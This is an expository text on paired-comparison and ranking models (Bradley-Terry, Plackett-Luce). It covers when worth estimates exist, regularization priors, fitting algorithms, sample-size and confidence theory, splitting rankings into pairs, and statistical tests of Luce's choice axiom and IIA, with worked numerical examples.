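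Short ballots may matter little for predicting who wins an election. Dickerson and colleagues took real ballots from 1,073 elections with at least five candidates and deleted everything below third place. The winner stayed the same in 96.8% of the elections. They assumed that voters wouldn't change their first three choices if they could rank only three candidates. Also, estimated worths could change even when the winner doesn't.

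## When do the data determine the worths, and can rankings be split into pairs?

Even with the right likelihood, the data may not determine the worths. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives an example in which A has beaten B in all five of their games. If B's worth is 1 and A's is w, the likelihood of these results is (w/(w + 1))⁵, which is 0.03 when w is 1, 0.62 when w is 10 and 0.95 when w is 100. The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as w grows, so no finite w maximizes it. An infinite worth would mean that A can never lose to B, and five games are far too few to show that.

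### Ford's condition

In 1957 L. R. Ford found the exact condition for avoiding this problem. The likelihood has a unique maximum, apart from the arbitrary scale, if and only if, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose no item in the second group has ever beaten one in the first. If we double all the worths in the first group, the probabilities of results within each group don't change, but the first group's wins over the second become more likely. Each further doubling raises the likelihood again, so it has no maximum. If the two groups have never met, doubling doesn't change the likelihood, so the data give no information about how the groups compare.

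An equivalent condition is that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Turner and colleagues give an example in which A beat B and D, B beat A and C, and C beat A. C never beat B directly, but C beat A and A beat B. Similar chains connect any two of A, B and C, so those three have finite worths. D never won, so its estimated worth is zero.

The same condition applies to rankings if "beats" means "is ranked above at least once". In top-k rankings, every listed item beats every unlisted one, so an item that nobody lists gets a worth of zero. In the NASCAR data, four drivers came last in every race they entered, so Hunter removed them and estimated worths for the other 83.

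Sparse data can easily fail the test. Hajek, Oh and Xu, in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, simulated 1,024 items that each took part in 16 paired comparisons, and the estimates were infinite. With 64 comparisons per item, the estimates were finite.

### Imaginary opponents and prior distributions

One solution is to drop the troublesome items or analyse each well-connected group separately. Another is to add imaginary results, and Glickman describes two ways to do this.

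The first, pseudo-games, adds δ wins in each direction between every pair of items, where δ can be a fraction. To choose δ, we can ask what chance A should have of beating B again after winning their only game. That chance is (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ), so choosing 75% gives δ = 0.5. With this δ, A's chance after five wins out of five is 5.5/6, or about 92%.

The second adds a phantom player with a worth of 1 and gives every real item ρ wins and ρ losses against it. Every item can then reach every other through the phantom, so Ford's condition always holds. Turner and colleagues' software does this by default, with ρ = 0.5. In the five-game example, this gives A a 94% chance of beating B.

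Adding imaginary results is equivalent to using a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different worths are before we see any data. One win and one loss against the phantom multiply the likelihood by w/(1 + w)², which favours worths near 1. Another common method, the ridge penalty, subtracts a multiple of the squared utilities from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to a normal prior on each utility. The two priors are similar for items near the average, but the ridge penalty pulls extreme items more strongly towards the average.

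A prior can also help when finite estimates already exist. Glickman fitted the model to the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season and chose ρ by testing how well each value predicted games left out of the fit. The best value was 40, equivalent to adding 80 imaginary games to each team's 162 real ones. This prior lowered the estimated chance that the best team, Milwaukee, would beat the worst, Colorado, from 80% to 71%.

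The effect is greatest for items with little data. In the NASCAR season, Jones and Pruett each entered one race and did well. According to *Bayesian inference for Plackett-Luce ranking models*, maximum likelihood ranks them first and second out of 83 drivers. With a gamma prior on the worths, they fall to the middle of the ranking, and Mark Martin, who entered all 36 races, comes first.

But finite estimates don't always mean that the data support a comparison. If A and B have beaten each other once, C and D have done the same, and there are no other games, then adding a phantom player gives all four the same estimated worth. The results support A's equality with B, but its equality with C comes entirely from the prior.

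### One step of Hunter's algorithm

The equations for the best worths usually have no direct solution, so most methods start with a guess and improve it repeatedly. Hunter's minorization-maximization (MM) algorithm first splits each record into successive choices. It then updates each worth by

new wᵢ = (number of choices that i won) / (sum of 1/T over the choices in which i was available)

where T is the total current worth of the items available in a choice. Subset rankings and top-k rankings differ only in which items count as available.

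Suppose we have three records:

- a subset ranking C, B, D, from a judge who saw only those three
- a top-two ranking A, C, from a judge who saw all four
- a single comparison in which D beat A

These records satisfy Ford's condition, since D beat A, A beat C, C beat B and B beat D. They contain five choices: C from {B, C, D}, B from {B, D}, A from {A, B, C, D}, C from {B, C, D} again, and D from {A, D}. If all the worths start at 1, the totals T are 3, 2, 4, 3 and 2.

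| Item | Choices won | Sum of 1/T | New worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.750 | 1.333 |
| B | 1 | 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/3 = 1.417 | 0.706 |
| C | 2 | 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.917 | 2.182 |
| D | 1 | 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.917 | 0.522 |

This step raises the likelihood from 0.0069 to 0.0186. Further steps raise it to its maximum of 0.0196, where the worths of A, B, C and D are in the proportions 2.94, 1.34, 6.28 and 1. C has a higher worth than A, even though A beat C in their only meeting, because A lost to D, the weakest item.

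The algorithm works because it replaces a difficult function with an easier one. Each choice contributes −ln T to the log-likelihood, which ties the worths of all the available items together. Hunter's algorithm replaces −ln T with the straight line that touches it at the current value of T. The curve never falls below this line, so any worths that raise the simpler function must raise the log-likelihood at least as much. In the simpler function, each item has its own separate part,

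(choices won) × ln wᵢ − (sum of 1/T) × wᵢ

and this is largest at the new worth given by the update. When all the data are pairs, this is the same method that Zermelo used for chess players.

### Newman's faster update

The MM algorithm can converge slowly. Suppose an item has won half its games against rivals whose worth is 1. Its worth should be 1, but the current estimate is x. The MM update gives (x + 1)/2, which removes only half the error.

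In 2023 the physicist Mark Newman rearranged the equations for pairs to get a different update:

new wᵢ = (sum of wⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ) over i's wins) / (sum of 1/(wᵢ + wⱼ) over i's losses)

where j is the opponent in each game. In the same example, this gives exactly 1 in a single step. When Fang and colleagues compared the two updates on one simulated dataset and three real ones, Newman's needed fewer passes through the data each time.

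Han, Lu and Xu (2026) show in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that the update is sure to converge only if we change one worth at a time and use each new value immediately. For example, suppose A has won three of four games against B, and both worths start at 1. If we update A first, it becomes 3, and B then stays at 1, which gives the correct ratio of 3. If we update both together, A becomes 3 and B becomes 1/3, so the ratio is 9. The next joint update returns both to 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

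Han and colleagues also study a family of updates that includes both Newman's and Zermelo's. They prove that Newman's is the fastest in the family for certain networks in which the items form two groups and each item is compared only with items from the other group. No one has proved that it is always the fastest, although it usually is in experiments.

Yeung, Kaiser and Radicchi (2025), in *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons*, extend Newman's update to rankings. In terms of choices, it is

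new wᵢ = (sum of (T − wᵢ)/T over choices i won) / (sum of 1/T over choices i was available for but lost)

In the example with three records, A's first update is 3/4 divided by 1/2, or 1.5. Yeung and colleagues report that their method is much faster than the traditional one. But the traditional update in their paper also counts last place as a choice from one item. This doesn't affect the final worths, but it keeps each new value closer to the old one, so the comparison may overstate the speed gain over Hunter's version.

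### Luce spectral ranking

Luce spectral ranking, which Maystre and Grossglauser proposed in 2015, estimates worths by modelling a walker who moves between items at random. Each choice in the data adds a path from every losing item to the winner, and the walker takes each path at a rate of 1/T. The walker therefore spends more time at items that often win, especially against strong rivals. An item's estimated worth is the long-run share of time the walker spends there.

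This works because, in the long run, the walker arrives at each item as often as they leave it. If the rates use the best-fitting worths, this balance gives the same equations as maximum likelihood.

We don't know those worths at the start, so the first run treats all items as equal, which makes T the number of items available. For the three records above, it gives A, B, C and D worths in the proportions 2.83, 0.55, 4.12 and 1. These are rough estimates and, unlike the maximum likelihood estimates, put D above B. Turner and colleagues say that a single run usually comes close to the maximum likelihood estimates, but three records are very few. Recalculating T with the new worths and repeating the process leads to the maximum likelihood estimates.

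### Gibbs sampling

The methods so far give one set of worths. Gibbs sampling produces many plausible sets, which shows how uncertain the worths are. Fang and colleagues credit Caron and Doucet (2012) with the version of Gibbs sampling for these models.

It uses the arrival times described earlier. If items arrive at rates equal to their worths, the wait for the first arrival in each choice follows an exponential distribution with rate T. We don't observe these waits, so the sampler invents them. It alternates between two steps:

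1. Given the current worths, draw a random wait for every choice.
2. Given the waits, draw a new worth for every item.

The second step is easy if each worth has a gamma prior with shape a and rate b. The new worth is then drawn from a gamma distribution whose shape is a plus the number of choices the item won, and whose rate is b plus the total wait in the choices where it was available. An item tends to get a high worth if it wins often and those waits are short.

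After many rounds, the draws represent the probability distribution of the worths given the data and the prior. If B's worth exceeds D's in 70% of the draws, B has a 70% probability of being better, assuming the model and prior are right. The average wait in a choice is 1/T, which is why the same sums appear in the MM update.

### How much data is enough?

Ford's condition determines whether finite estimates exist, but not whether they are accurate. Accuracy depends partly on the shape of the comparison graph, which joins items that people have compared. An important measure of this shape is the spectral gap, which is zero if the graph is in separate pieces and small if few comparisons link two large parts of it.

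Fang and colleagues found a very small gap in records of professional tennis from 1980 to 2024: 0.053 on their scale, compared with 0.532 for contests between vervet monkeys. Players from different eras rarely meet, so we can compare them only through chains of intermediate opponents, and errors build up along the chains.

Hajek and colleagues prove limits on accuracy that depend on this graph. They recommend choosing at random which items each judge ranks, since random graphs tend to have large spectral gaps. For n items, the total number of places in all the rankings must grow at least as fast as n. With random assignment, growth proportional to n ln n is enough.

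The length of the rankings matters too. If the number of places stays the same and the judges see random sets of items, Hajek and colleagues' lower bound on the squared error is proportional to

1 / [1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/k]

where k is the number of items in each ranking. This is 4 for pairs, 2.09 for rankings of four items and 1.41 for rankings of ten, and it approaches 1 for very long rankings. By this measure, ten rankings of ten items are worth about 141 separate paired comparisons. This is more than their 100 places might suggest, but far fewer than the 450 pairs they imply.

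Recent theory deals with very large, sparse datasets in which the number of items, n, grows with the data. Fang and colleagues report that if every pair is equally likely to meet, the largest error in the estimated utilities shrinks to zero as long as the average number of opponents per item grows at least in proportion to ln n. This is close to the minimum, because with many fewer opponents some items would probably have none. For 10,000 items, ln n is about 9, but the theory doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so nine opponents each may not be enough.

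Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, prove similar results for rankings of different lengths on uneven graphs. They assume the length of the rankings and the range of utilities stay bounded. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, extend this to models with more explanatory variables than comparisons, if only a few variables matter.

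An item's standard error is usually proportional to one over the square root of the number of rankings that include it. But an item with plenty of data can still have a poor estimate if the items it is compared with have little. Han and Xu therefore need stricter limits on how uneven the graph can be to calculate standard errors than to prove that the estimates approach the true worths.

The choice of reference item also affects standard errors. Turner and colleagues analyse taste tests of six chocolate puddings. The sixth brand's utility has a standard error of 0.192 when measured from the first brand, but 0.127 when measured from the average. They recommend quasi standard errors, which do not depend on the reference and give a good approximation for any comparison between two brands.

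### Confidence intervals for ranks

People often care more about an item's rank than its worth, but ranks are harder to work with. They are whole numbers, so a tiny change in one utility can move an item several places or none. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* explains that this is why the usual large-sample theory and the ordinary bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled data, both fail for ranks. Draws from a Gibbs sampler also give a range for each rank, but that range can miss the true rank more often than its stated percentage suggests.

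A safer approach starts with intervals for the utilities. Suppose we are 95% confident that all four of these intervals are correct at once:

| Item | Interval for utility | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 to 1.8 | 1 or 2 |
| B | 0.9 to 1.5 | 1 or 2 |
| C | 0.3 to 0.8 | 3 or 4 |
| D | −0.4 to 0.4 | 3 or 4 |

B's interval lies entirely above those of C and D but overlaps A's, so B must be first or second. Ranks inferred this way are all correct whenever the utility intervals are all correct.

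Intervals for the differences between items can give narrower ranges, because two items' separate intervals may overlap even when the data clearly favour one item. Fang and colleagues recommend building the intervals for differences with the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap, which weights each comparison randomly to estimate the likely size of the largest error among all the differences.

*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* proposes a method that doesn't need a large sample. The method simulates the random noise in the model many times and finds which orders of the items could have produced the observed data with similar noise. The resulting set contains the true order with at least the stated probability, if the model is right. When items are close together, any set with this guarantee will contain many possible orders.

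### Splitting rankings into pairs

Rank breaking replaces a ranking with the paired comparisons it implies, so an analyst can use Bradley-Terry software. For example, the order B, C, D implies that B beats C, B beats D and C beats D. Full breaking uses all the implied pairs.

Full breaking is consistent under Plackett-Luce: the estimates approach the true worths as the number of rankings grows. This follows from the result about deleting items. If B, C and D have worths 3, 2 and 1, then B ranks above C with probability 3/5 whether or not D is included. The odds of B over C from all implied pairs are therefore 1.5, which equals the ratio of their worths.

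Using only neighbouring places gives the wrong answer. B comes immediately above C in the orders B, C, D and D, B, C, which have a total probability of 1/3 + 1/10 = 0.433. C comes immediately above B in C, B, D and D, C, B, with probability 1/4 + 1/15 = 0.317, so the odds of B being above C in a neighbouring pair are only 1.37. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the neighbouring pairs gives worths in the proportions 2.34, 1.74 and 1, and collecting more rankings does not correct them. The error arises because whether we see a comparison depends on its result, as it does when a newspaper prints only the top two finishers.

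We can tell which breakings are consistent by looking at the successive choices. Whenever B and C are both still available, the odds that B rather than C takes the next place are 3 to 2. So if we compare the item chosen at some stage with every item still left, each pair has the right odds. This holds whether we use only the first choice (position-1 breaking), every choice (full breaking), or any other combination of stages. Breaking a ranking into neighbouring pairs is not consistent, because it compares each chosen item with only one of the remaining items, and the next choice determines which one.

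The same rule works for top-k rankings. If a voter names C first and A second out of four candidates, we should compare C with the other three, and A with B and D. We should leave out B against D because the ballot doesn't order them. According to Hajek and colleagues, Azari Soufiani and others had already proved consistency for complete rankings, using a method that matches observed and predicted frequencies instead of maximizing a likelihood.

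### What splitting costs

Pairs from the same ranking that share an item are not independent, as we saw with partial orders. Treating them as independent doesn't bias the estimated worths in large samples, but it makes the standard errors too small.

Han and Xu give a formula for the correct standard errors. When all items have equal worths and each ranking covers k items, the correct standard errors are the ordinary ones multiplied by the square root of (k + 1)/3. For rankings of ten items, this nearly doubles them. An analyst who uses the ordinary standard errors will often find differences between items that don't exist.

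Hajek and colleagues also consider splitting each ranking into pairs that share no items, which avoids the problem. For example, a ranking of four items might give one comparison between A and C and another between B and D. The pairs are independent under Plackett-Luce if the analyst chooses them without looking at the result. Ordinary standard errors are then correct, but the method wastes much of the data.

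The next table gives the fraction of the whole ranking's information that each of the two approaches keeps when the worths are equal. An approach that keeps half the information needs twice as many rankings for the same accuracy.

| Items ranked | Kept by pairs that share no items | Kept by full breaking | Correction to full breaking's standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 94% | × 1.29 |
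| 10 | 35% | 87% | × 1.91 |
| 20 | 30% | 83% | × 2.65 |

Full breaking therefore loses little accuracy when the items have similar worths. Han and Xu also found in simulations that the true standard errors from full breaking were only slightly larger than those from the full likelihood. The loss can be greater when worths vary widely. In Hajek and colleagues' simulations, the best items had about 55 times the worth of the worst, and full breaking had roughly twice the smallest possible squared error.

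When rankings have different lengths, the longest can dominate the estimates, since a ranking of ten items contains 45 pairs and a ranking of two contains one. Hajek and colleagues give each pair from a ranking of k items a weight of 1/(k − 1), so that each item's comparisons in that ranking have a total weight of 1.

Han and Xu recommend full breaking mainly because its standard errors are easier to calculate. Their formula for the full likelihood sums over every possible order of the items in a ranking, which takes about 720 times as much computation as full breaking for eight items. However, an analyst can get standard errors without that sum, from the curvature of the log-likelihood for the observed rankings. Fitting the whole rankings is then usually practical, and it avoids the loss of information from splitting them into pairs.

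Yeung and colleagues tested whether splitting rankings into pairs makes predictions worse. They fitted Plackett-Luce to whole rankings and Bradley-Terry to the implied pairs, then predicted rankings left out of the fit. Their data included football tournaments, author lists of scientific papers, surveys about sushi and university courses, and elections at the American Psychological Association. Whole rankings generally gave better predictions, except in the elections, where splitting made no difference. If Plackett-Luce were exactly right, the gap should shrink as the data grow, because both methods would approach the same worths. A gap that persists in a large dataset would suggest that no single set of worths describes every place in the rankings.

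## Where is the choice axiom plausible, and how can it be tested?

The choice axiom is most plausible when one person compares clearly distinct options on a single quality. The noise in each option's appeal should be independent of the noise in the others', and an option's worth shouldn't depend on which other options are available. If the choices come from many people, those people should have similar tastes. Few everyday choices meet all these conditions, so testing the axiom on real data would be useful, but good tests are hard to design.

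### Conditions that favour the axiom

Under the axiom, removing one option must raise the probabilities of all the others by the same proportion. If A, B, C and D have worths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, removing A raises the probabilities of B, C and D by two-thirds, from 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, describe a similar restriction, under which an option that improves must take the same percentage of choices from every rival.

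Suppose a shop stops selling coffee brand A. If C is a near copy of A, most of A's buyers will probably switch to C, and B and D will gain little. The gains will also be uneven if A's buyers share a taste for strong coffee and only B is strong. If A was the most expensive brand, removing it may make B look expensive, which changes B's worth. Each of these effects violates the axiom, and experiments with similar options and decoys have produced such effects.

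The table applies the conditions to three kinds of choice.

| Condition | Choosing the heaviest weight | Races | Shopping among brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close substitutes | Usually holds | Usually holds | Often fails, since many brands are near copies |
| One judge or similar tastes | Holds if one person does all the lifting | No judge, but a track may suit some competitors | Usually fails |
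| One quality compared | Holds | Holds, since only the finishing order counts | Fails, since shoppers weigh price, taste and size |
| Independent noise | Plausible | Fails if teammates help each other | Fails if a passing mood favours several similar brands |
| Worth unaffected by the offer | Mostly holds, though a heavy weight may make the next feel light | Fails if tactics depend on who enters | Fails if one price makes another look cheap |

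The choice axiom is less plausible when some competitors share a source of noise that others don't, such as rain in a race where half the drivers have wet-weather tyres. A headwind that slows every runner equally doesn't cause this problem.

Even judgments of weight may violate the axiom, because these conditions don't specify the noise distribution. Suppose A feels heavier than B two times in three, and a third weight, C, is as heavy as B. With Gumbel noise, the odds of choosing A over B are 2 whether or not C is present. With independent normal noise, as in Thurstone's model, adding C raises the odds from 2 to about 2.13. The axiom is then false, but accurate enough for most purposes.

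### Experiments on perception and prestige

The most direct test is to offer the same two items both as a pair and as part of a larger set, then compare the odds of choosing one over the other. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reports Luce's 1959 calculation that comparing a pair with a triple in this way would seem to need thousands of choices.

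This is because the variance of the logarithm of the estimated odds is roughly one over the number of times the first item was chosen, plus one over the number of times the second was chosen. The next table gives estimates, based on this variance, of how many choices an experimenter needs for an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level.

| Odds in the pair | Odds in the triple | Choices needed from each set |
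|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | about 490 |
| 1 | 1.2 | about 2,400 |
| 2 | 2.13 | about 20,000 |

The first two rows assume that the third item gets a third of the choices. The last row is the example with normal noise, so an experiment on weights would need about 40,000 judgements to tell Luce's model from Thurstone's. An experiment with a few hundred judgements can detect only large violations, and a result that fits the axiom may just mean that the experiment was too small.

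In research on recognising speech and letters, the axiom is known as the constant-ratio rule. Suppose a listener who hears "ba" through noise answers "ba" 60% of the time, "da" 24% and "ga" 16%. If "ga" is no longer allowed, the rule predicts that they will answer "ba" 60/(60 + 24) of the time, or about 71%. Here the items are the possible answers, and each sound gives them a different set of worths.

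Perceptual experiments have had mixed results. In one, where people had either two or three possible responses, the axiom predicted fairly accurately how their biases towards particular responses would change with the number available. But it couldn't explain how the biases in their first choices were related to those in their second choices. In another, two students judged the loudness of eight sounds using eight categories. Thurstone's model fitted their answers, while a model based on Luce's theory fitted badly, especially when the experimenters rewarded some answers more than others. This is weak evidence against the axiom itself, because only two people took part and a model of category judgements needs assumptions beyond the axiom.

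Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974), in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*, tested the axiom and the ranking postulate separately by asking people either to compare the prestige of occupations in pairs or to rank them. They found qualified support for the axiom but none for the postulate, which is an important warning for anyone using Plackett-Luce. They concluded that worths could measure prestige on a ratio scale, where it makes sense to call one job twice as prestigious as another, but that researchers who collect rankings need to structure the task carefully.

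Luce reviewed two decades of research in *The choice axiom after twenty years* (1977). He accepted that the axiom holds only under delicate conditions, but thought that complex theories in economics and sociology still needed simple assumptions of this kind, even if those assumptions were only approximately true.

### Which choice sets can reveal a violation?

A dataset can contradict the axiom only if its choice sets together have more free probabilities than its items have free worths. Without the axiom, a choice set of k items has k − 1 free probabilities. Under the axiom, n items have n − 1 free worths. The difference between the two totals is the number of restrictions that the data could violate. This count assumes that no probability is zero and that the choice sets link all the items together.

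| Choice sets observed | Free probabilities | Free worths | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {A, B} and {B, C} | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All three pairs | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| {A, B} and {A, B, C} | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All three pairs and {A, B, C} | 5 | 2 | 3 |

In the first two rows, some set of worths fits any results perfectly. Seshadri and Ugander describe the same condition using a network that links each item to every choice set containing it. If the network has no closed loops, the data can't test the axiom.

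The third and fourth rows each have one restriction to test, which is the product rule when the data cover all three pairs and IIA when they cover a pair and the triple.

Pairs alone can't test IIA across choice sets, because testing it requires comparing the odds of two items in two different sets that contain both, and only one pair contains both. If the pairwise probabilities violate the product rule, no worths can fit them and the axiom is false. But if they satisfy it, choices from larger sets could still follow almost any pattern, as the comparison of Gumbel noise with its mirror image showed.

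### Refitting after dropping an option

Economists often have data in which everyone chose from the same set, so they can't compare odds between sets. They usually fit the multinomial logit model, which uses the Plackett-Luce formula for first choices but calculates each option's utility from measured characteristics. For instance, a travel model might multiply each option's price and journey time by coefficients estimated from the data.

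Hausman and McFadden's test compares two estimates of these coefficients. Suppose commuters choose between a car, a bus and the subway. The analyst fits the model to everyone, then removes those who took the subway and refits it as though the others had only a car and a bus to choose from. Under IIA, the remaining commuters should divide between car and bus just as they would if there were no subway. Both fits then estimate the same coefficients, so the estimates should differ only by chance.

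For a single coefficient, the test statistic is

T = (restricted estimate − full estimate)² / (variance of restricted estimate − variance of full estimate)

The formula subtracts the variances because the two fits share data and the full fit is more precise. If the model is right and the sample is large, T exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. With several coefficients, the formula uses matrices and the threshold is higher.

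Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households, each of which had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. When they removed the households without a dryer, the estimated effect of running costs almost tripled. T was 20.9 for six coefficients, above the 1% threshold of 16.8. When they removed the owners of electric dryers instead, T was 94.1, and the new estimates implied that people preferred dryers with higher running costs.

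This looks like evidence against IIA, which makes sense because gas and electric dryers are closer substitutes for each other than either is for having no dryer. But Hausman and McFadden warn that they were testing IIA and their choice of variables together. Their data also recorded which dryers people owned, not which ones they had considered buying, and some households may have had no real choice.

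Their paper gives a simpler example of the difficulty. Option 1 has a feature that options 2 and 3 lack, and the model's only coefficient measures that feature's appeal. The model therefore gives options 2 and 3 equal worths. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 500 choose option 1, 280 choose option 2 and 220 choose option 3. The estimated coefficient is ln(500/250) = 0.693 with all three options and ln(500/280) = 0.580 without option 3. The variances of these estimates differ by 220/(280 × 500) = 0.00157, so T is about 8.2 and the test rejects the model.

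Yet worths of 500, 280 and 220 would fit these choices exactly. The test shows only that option 2 is more popular than option 3, which might be due to a characteristic that the analyst left out. If the analyst gives each option its own worth and uses no characteristics, dropping an option doesn't change the ratios between the others, so there is nothing to test. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, likewise notes that the result of any IIA test depends critically on how the analyst sets up the model.

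### How reliable is the refitting test?

Hausman and McFadden calculated that, in their three-option example with 1,000 choices, the test wrongly rejects a true model almost exactly 5% of the time, as it should. It does worse in more realistic settings. Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, simulated choices from four options 10,000 times for each of several sample sizes. They compared the test with two others:

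- **The Small-Hsiao test** also drops an option, but it first splits the sample at random to correct a bias in an earlier test. The result can therefore depend on the split.
- **Fok and Paap's pairs test** looks at each pair of options in turn, using only the people who chose one of the two. It then checks whether a single set of coefficients fits all the pairs.

In the data for the pairs test, everyone chose from all four options rather than just two, so the test also depends on the analyst's choice of variables.

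The next table shows how often each test rejected the logit model at the 5% level. In the lower half, the choices came from a model in which some options are closer substitutes than others, so rejection is correct. Fok and Paap adjusted the thresholds in that half so that every test had the same false-alarm rate.

| True model and test | 400 choices | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
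| Logit: Hausman-McFadden | 15% | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| Logit: Small-Hsiao | 7% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Logit: pairs test | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Close substitutes: Hausman-McFadden | 10% | 25% | 69% | 81% |
| Close substitutes: Small-Hsiao | 6% | 10% | 26% | 42% |
| Close substitutes: pairs test | 64% | 80% | 94% | 97% |

With 1,000 choices, the Hausman-McFadden test gives three times as many false alarms as it should, and after adjustment it still misses three-quarters of the real violations. False alarms become even more common if an analyst drops each of the four options in turn and reports any rejection, because each extra test adds another chance of one. The pairs test is much better here, but it also often misses subtle violations. When the noise was independent and normal with equal variance across options, it rejected the logit model only 39% of the time, even with 10,000 choices.

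Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, simulated the common tests and found that how often they wrongly reject IIA depends on how the explanatory variables are distributed. The results agreed with an earlier impression that the tests often reject IIA when the options seem distinct and often accept it when they are close substitutes, the opposite of what an analyst wants. Cheng and Long concluded that tests based on dropping options are unsatisfactory for applied work.

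The Hausman-McFadden statistic can be negative, although it is meant to be a squared distance, because the estimated variance from the restricted fit isn't always larger than the one from the full fit. Hausman and McFadden occasionally got negative values, but an alternative variance estimate always gave them a small positive value, far below the threshold for rejection.

### Why a general test needs so much data

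Seshadri and Ugander asked whether a better test could solve these problems, and proved a lower bound on the number of choices any test of IIA needs. The test must distinguish choice probabilities that satisfy IIA from any that are at least a distance δ from satisfying it, where distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event. They judged each test by its worst-case error.

If the test has to cover every possible choice set from n items, the limit grows in proportion to

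√(n × 2ⁿ) / ((ln n)^(5/2) × δ²)

This roughly doubles with every two items added. Going from 20 items to 40 multiplies it by more than 800. The theorem doesn't give the exact number of choices for a particular n, but no statistic can avoid growth of this kind.

IIA is hard to test because it can fail in an enormous number of ways that leave the simplest summaries of the data unchanged. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, each item wins half its comparisons, just as it would if all three were equally good, so Bradley-Terry estimates equal worths. Seshadri and Ugander build many such cycles across larger choice sets, and each cycle can run in either direction. A general test has to detect every combination of directions, and a small sample contains too little information about each one.

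The result doesn't mean that every test of IIA is hopeless. It concerns the worst case, and two kinds of test avoid the exponential growth:

- **Tests on fewer choice sets.** If only pairs matter, the limit grows in proportion to n instead of exponentially. For a single cycle of pairs, such as A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, the limit doesn't grow with n at all. Seshadri and Ugander suggest starting with such a cycle when data are very limited.
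- **Tests against a specific alternative.** An analyst who suspects that two options are close substitutes can add one parameter for their similarity and test whether it improves the fit. This needs far less data because the test looks for one kind of violation.

Tests that look for only some violations gain efficiency by ignoring others. A test on pairs provides no evidence about triples, and a test for close substitutes may miss the effect of a decoy. A rejection also may not identify the cause. In the dryer data, Hausman and McFadden also tried a model that grouped gas dryers with no dryer, which makes little sense. One standard test rejected the logit model even more strongly against this grouping than against the sensible one, with statistics of 528.9 and 26.7.

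An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which violations would matter. A shop that stocks the same six brands but sometimes runs out of one needs to test only the full set and the six sets of five, because the other 50 sets of two or more brands don't affect its decisions.

### Testing Bradley-Terry and transitivity on pairs

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) presents a test for pairwise comparisons that needs about as little data as theory allows. Makur and Singh measure a violation by squaring the gaps between the true pairwise probabilities and those of the closest Bradley-Terry model. If people compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest violation any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Makur and Singh prove that their test achieves this rate under certain conditions on the comparison graph and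 the probabilities. Their result agrees with Seshadri and Ugander's limit for pairs, though the two papers measure violations differently.

The number of comparisons per pair, k, doesn't have to grow with the number of items. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs but only 99 free worths, so the model imposes 4,851 restrictions. A few comparisons per pair give little evidence about any one restriction, but together they can show that the model is wrong. Combining evidence this way doesn't overcome Seshadri and Ugander's exponential limit, because that limit covers violations hidden in an exponentially growing number of choice sets.

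When a test rejects the model, we still need to find out why. Makur and Singh treat "i at home to j" and "j at home to i" as different comparisons, so their test can reject Bradley-Terry just because teams play better at home. An extra parameter for home advantage would fix that, but a cycle like rock-paper-scissors is a more serious problem for the model.

An analyst can separate these cases by testing a weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles without requiring the exact product rule. Fang and colleagues point to later work by Makur and Singh on testing it. If the data violate the condition, replacing the logistic function with Thurstone's normal one won't help, since both models imply it. If the data satisfy the condition but fail the test of Bradley-Terry, the items may still have a sensible order from strongest to weakest, and a different formula might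 fit.

Small violations can affect the order too. Makur and Singh compare the Bradley-Terry order with the Borda order, which ranks items by their average chance of beating the others. They prove that a violation proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of items, can make the two orders differ. When each pair has only a few comparisons, the smallest detectable violation shrinks at the same rate. Data on many items could therefore pass the test even though the two methods would order some items differently.

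## What goes wrong when options are alike, people differ or the offer changes preferences?

Luce's axiom can fail because some options are close substitutes, because the data mix people with different tastes, or because people judge an option partly by the other options offered. The first two causes are easy to miss because every pairwise comparison can still fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, in which case the problem appears only when people choose among three or more options.

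### Similar options

The best-known objection to the axiom comes from Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. According to Blavatskyy (2024), *Debreu's choice model*, the three options in the original example were a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony with a different conductor. The listener picks Debussy over either Beethoven recording three times in five, and is indifferent between the two conductors. The worths are then 3, 2 and 2, so with all three on offer the listener should pick Debussy only 3/7 of the time. Adding a second conductor would therefore make someone who prefers Debussy choose Beethoven more often than not. It seems far more likely that they would still pick Debussy three times in five and divide the rest between the conductors.

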